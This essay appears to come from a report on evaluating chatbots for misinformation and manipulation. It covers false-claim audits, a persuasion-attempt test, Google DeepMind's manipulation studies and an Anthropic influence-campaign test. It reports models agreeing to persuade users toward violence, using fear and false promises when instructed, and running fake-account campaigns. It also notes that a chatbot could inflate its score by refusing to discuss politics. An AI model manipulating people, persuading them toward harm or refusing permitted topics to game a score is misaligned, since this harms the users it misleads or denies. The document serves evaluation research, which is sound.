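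Tests with a wider range of news questions have also found many errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. When those same answers were judged on accuracy, bias and choice of sources, 90% failed, so the broader standard more than doubled the failure rate.

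### Ten claims are a small sample

Lin and Blachez tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China claims. In response to neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% of the time in Mandarin. Each percentage covers 220 answers, but answers about the same claim are probably correlated, as answers to reworded prompts are. The subject mattered more than the language, with a rate of 35% for claims about Taiwan and 20% for claims about the West. A different set of ten claims could therefore have changed the overall rate as much as switching languages did.

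Results for individual chatbots are less certain still. Meta AI's rate was 10% in English and 25% in Mandarin, a difference of three answers out of 20. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such sources only 4% of the time. If that were still the true rate, the probability of three or more such answers in 20 would be only about 4%, so the rate may well have risen. The size of any increase is unknown, because 3 out of 20 is compatible with any true rate from about 3% to 38%.

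Small audits are better at finding large problems than subtle ones. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time. This would be a serious weakness even if the true rate were ten points lower.

### Repeating a falsehood and writing one on request

A chatbot that answers a neutral question with a falsehood has made a mistake, whereas one that writes a false news report when asked has complied with a harmful request similar to those in an ordinary prompt set. Developers can reduce mistakes by giving the chatbot better sources, but the right response to a malicious request is often to refuse.

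A combined score can hide which problem a chatbot has. When Marchl and colleagues also tested Claude on ten pro-Iran claims, it repeated falsehoods in 4 of 20 answers to neutral and leading questions, but in none of its 10 answers to malicious requests. The combined rate of 13% doesn't describe its behaviour in either situation.

Refusals also complicate comparisons over time. NewsGuard (2025) found that chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), companies had meanwhile given chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the news neither repeats false claims nor corrects them. Auditors therefore need to report refusals separately, as in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), where chatbots repeated the false claim in 20%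 of responses, gave no answer in 5% and debunked the claim in 75%.

Developers can test compliance with malicious requests much as they test other refusals. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports results on 300 election-related requests that break the company's rules and 300 legitimate ones. The model gave no harmful answers to the rule-breaking requests and refused none of the legitimate ones. By the rule of three, its failure rate on similar harmful requests is probably below about 1%. This test does not measure whether the model gives voters accurate information.

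Even requests to write something can have a better response than simply complying or refusing. In one of Anthropic's less clear-cut cases, the model wrote a voter registration message but changed a line implying that it might already be too late to register. That line could have discouraged people from voting, the opposite of what the user wanted.

### Why a list of false claims goes out of date

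Claims tend to become easier for models to fact-check as they age. NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that a model's answers may improve greatly once fact-checks enter its training data. A claim is therefore likely to be hardest soon after it appears, before many fact-checkers have written about it. Most of the claims in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* were older than the test, so the results may not apply to breaking news.

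Publishing a correction doesn't always work, though. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims before and after the charity wrote about those claims.

Companies can also fix their systems' responses to the particular questions in an audit. After NPR told Microsoft which questions had produced bad answers, the company's search engine, Bing, stopped showing AI summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its answers. A second test with the same questions would therefore overstate any improvement.

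Correct answers can also go out of date. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, testers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. None of the chatbots repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions, but they sometimes presented old rules or figures as current. They also gave rules that applied in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. To catch outdated answers, testers have to keep their own answer key up to date.

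Replacing old claims with new ones makes results hard to compare over time, as changing any prompt set does. The share of answers in NewsGuard's audits that repeated a false claim was 20% in July 2025, 35% in the report published that September, and above 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The share may have risen and then fallen because the chatbots changed or because the claims became harder and then easier. Auditors can't settle the question by repeating last year's audit, because a chatbot with web access would now find different pages.

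### Whether a model agrees to persuade

To test for manipulation, testers first need to distinguish it from honest persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. They treat the attempt as harmful in itself because it fails to respect the person's right to decide. The outcome is a further harm if the person changes a belief or acts against their own interests.

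*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures only whether a model tries to persuade. In its Attempt to Persuade Eval, the researchers tell a model to convince a user of a statement. Another model plays the user, who starts out disagreeing. A grader labels each message as an attempt to persuade, a refusal or neither. The 600 statements range from harmless facts to 100 calls for acts such as violence and human trafficking. Because no real person receives the messages, the researchers can cover topics that would be unethical to test on people.

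Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements. For the 100 most harmful statements, GPT-4o tried in 59 cases and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 30 each, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused nearly all. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to help directly with the same acts, it refused every time, so it would have received a perfect score on a prompt set containing only direct requests. These models are now old, but newer prompt sets will also miss this behavior unless testers include requests to persuade.

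The grader agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of a deliberately difficult sample (κ = 0.66). Using other models as the grader or the user gave GPT-4o attempt rates between 56% and 74%, so the main finding doesn't depend on one grader. The grader was much worse at rating the strength of an attempt. On a 100-level scale, it picked the right level about 2% of the time, barely better than guessing. Testers therefore don't yet have a usable severity scale to combine with the attempt rate.

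The test counts a clumsy message as much as a brilliant one. Kowal and colleagues defend this by arguing that a message that fails with one reader may work on another, and that models can produce messages cheaply for a great many readers. The test also openly instructs the model to persuade, which is a more serious limitation. It can't detect a model that manipulates people without being asked, or one that first builds trust over several months.

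### Whether people change their minds

Experiments with real people measure how much a model changes their beliefs. Participants state a belief, talk to a model that argues for one side, and state their belief again. A control group states its belief twice without talking to the model. If agreement with the model's side rises by 10 points on a 100-point scale among those who talked to the model and by 2 points in the control group, the estimated effect is 8 points.

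Akbulut and colleagues summarise two large studies of this kind from 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people mainly through the amount of factual information in their answers, and that personalisation and model size mattered less. Lin and colleagues found that models could persuade voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

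These findings make a large change in belief hard to interpret. Someone who changes their mind after seeing good evidence has been persuaded rationally, and may be better off. Kowal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which conversations with a model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The same ability could also serve a dishonest campaign. Belief change therefore measures how persuasive a model is, and testers have to check separately whether its claims were true and its methods fair.

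### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both attempts at manipulation and their outcomes. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third of them read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked for at least five rounds with the model, which had a hidden goal. With half of this group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or false promises. With the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone.

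Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus. The researchers compared the groups with an odds ratio,

OR = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)],

where *a* is the share of people who changed sides (or took some other action) after talking to the model, and *b* is the share who did so after reading the cards. If *a* is 30% and *b* is 20%, the odds ratio is about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model had no more effect than the cards.

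In the public policy studies, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions had similar effects on people, and both had more effect than the cards on three of the four measures. In finance, the instructions increased only the share of people who became surer of a view they already held. In health, the version told to manipulate made more people change sides than the other version or the cards did.

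The comparison between the two versions is the study's best evidence about manipulation itself, because a conversation differs from a set of cards in many other ways. It suggests that manipulative techniques often added little to ordinary argument. A cheaper test that only counted such techniques would therefore poorly predict how many people a model could influence.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. This doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, because the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

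The counts also depend on how accurately a language model graded each message. It correctly graded 94.8% of the clear examples that experts had labelled, but only 57.3% of a set chosen to include borderline cases.

The results varied too much across topics and countries for a single manipulation score to mean much. Gemini was most effective on finance and least on health, although the health cards were unusually persuasive, which made the model look weaker by comparison. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

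Ethics also limits what such experiments can measure. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't deliberately cause significant harm to participants, so Akbulut and colleagues used invented supplements and bonuses of a few dollars.

### Influence campaigns run by agents

Someone running an influence campaign may care more about managing hundreds of fake accounts than about winning one argument. Anthropic tests this ability on a simulated social network. The model tries to lower turnout for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions within a country in the other. The score is the share of 70 criteria that the model meets, such as posting at realistic times for an account's claimed location. Anthropic runs each scenario nine times, with three levels of resistance from the platform, and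 uses versions of the models with reduced safety training.

| Model | Lowering turnout | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 67.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 5 would still need a lot of human direction. The models with full safety training refused almost immediately because both scenarios openly break the company's rules. A real operator would be more likely to hide the purpose and ask for a few ordinary-looking posts at a time. The multi-turn test described in the first section is closer to this, since its simulated user reveals a deceptive purpose gradually.

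The criteria measure how well a model runs a campaign, but not whether the campaign convinces anyone. A model could meet 73% of them without changing any votes, and a crude campaign might succeed because one post happened to spread.

### Long relationships, vulnerable people and whole societies

All of these tests are short. Kowal and colleagues mostly used three rounds of conversation, and Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs right after a single session, but someone with a companion chatbot may talk to it every day for a year. Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship, romance and mental health for later work. Deployment simulation can estimate how often a model encourages emotional reliance, but it replaces only one answer in a conversation. A trial that randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot for several months would be more informative, but as slow as the laboratory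 trials of uplift.

Averages can also conceal strong effects on a few people. A campaign might target only the people it can most easily influence, using what it knows about them. The evidence on such targeting is mixed. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects from personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the studies may have defined personalisation differently. They did not test techniques that exploit vulnerable people, and an ethics committee would probably reject many experiments that did.

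Any of these experiments could miss an effect that is small but matters across a whole society. Suppose researchers compare two groups of 3,367 people, each equal to a third of the participants in Google DeepMind's studies, and about half of each group ends up supporting a policy. The standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, so the researchers could not detect an effect of 0.1 points. Among 50 million users, an effect of that size would change 50,000 people's minds about the policy.

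A chatbot could have such an effect without saying anything false. Lin and Blachez searched for stock phrases of Chinese propaganda and found them in 7% of English answers and 18% of Mandarin answers. Many of these phrases are slogans or opinions, so an audit for false claims would miss them. One slogan in one answer hardly matters, but millions of people may receive answers with the same slant.

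### Whether to include these harms in headline scores

Artificial Analysis left manipulation out of the first version of its Safety Index because the right response is a matter of judgment. There are also practical reasons for caution. The failure rate in NewsGuard's audit of chatbots, which counts refusals to answer as failures, fell from 40% to 25% between June and July 2025. If an audit like this made up a fifth of a safety score, the average score would have risen by three points in a month, possibly only because the claims being tested had changed. Depending on the scoring rule, a developer might also improve its score by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

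The case for including misinformation and manipulation in safety rankings is that buyers may assume a safety score covers safety in general, and developers have more reason to work on what public rankings measure. Ordinary users are also much more likely to encounter these harms than instructions for a weapon.

A harmfulness score could reasonably include tests of whether a model will try to persuade people to commit violence, because hardly anyone disputes the right response. Audits of false claims are more useful when reported separately from the score, with the date, languages and number of claims stated. Belief-change experiments need thousands of participants and their results differ between countries, so they are too slow and expensive for ranking 56 models and better suited to studying a few of the most capable ones in depth.
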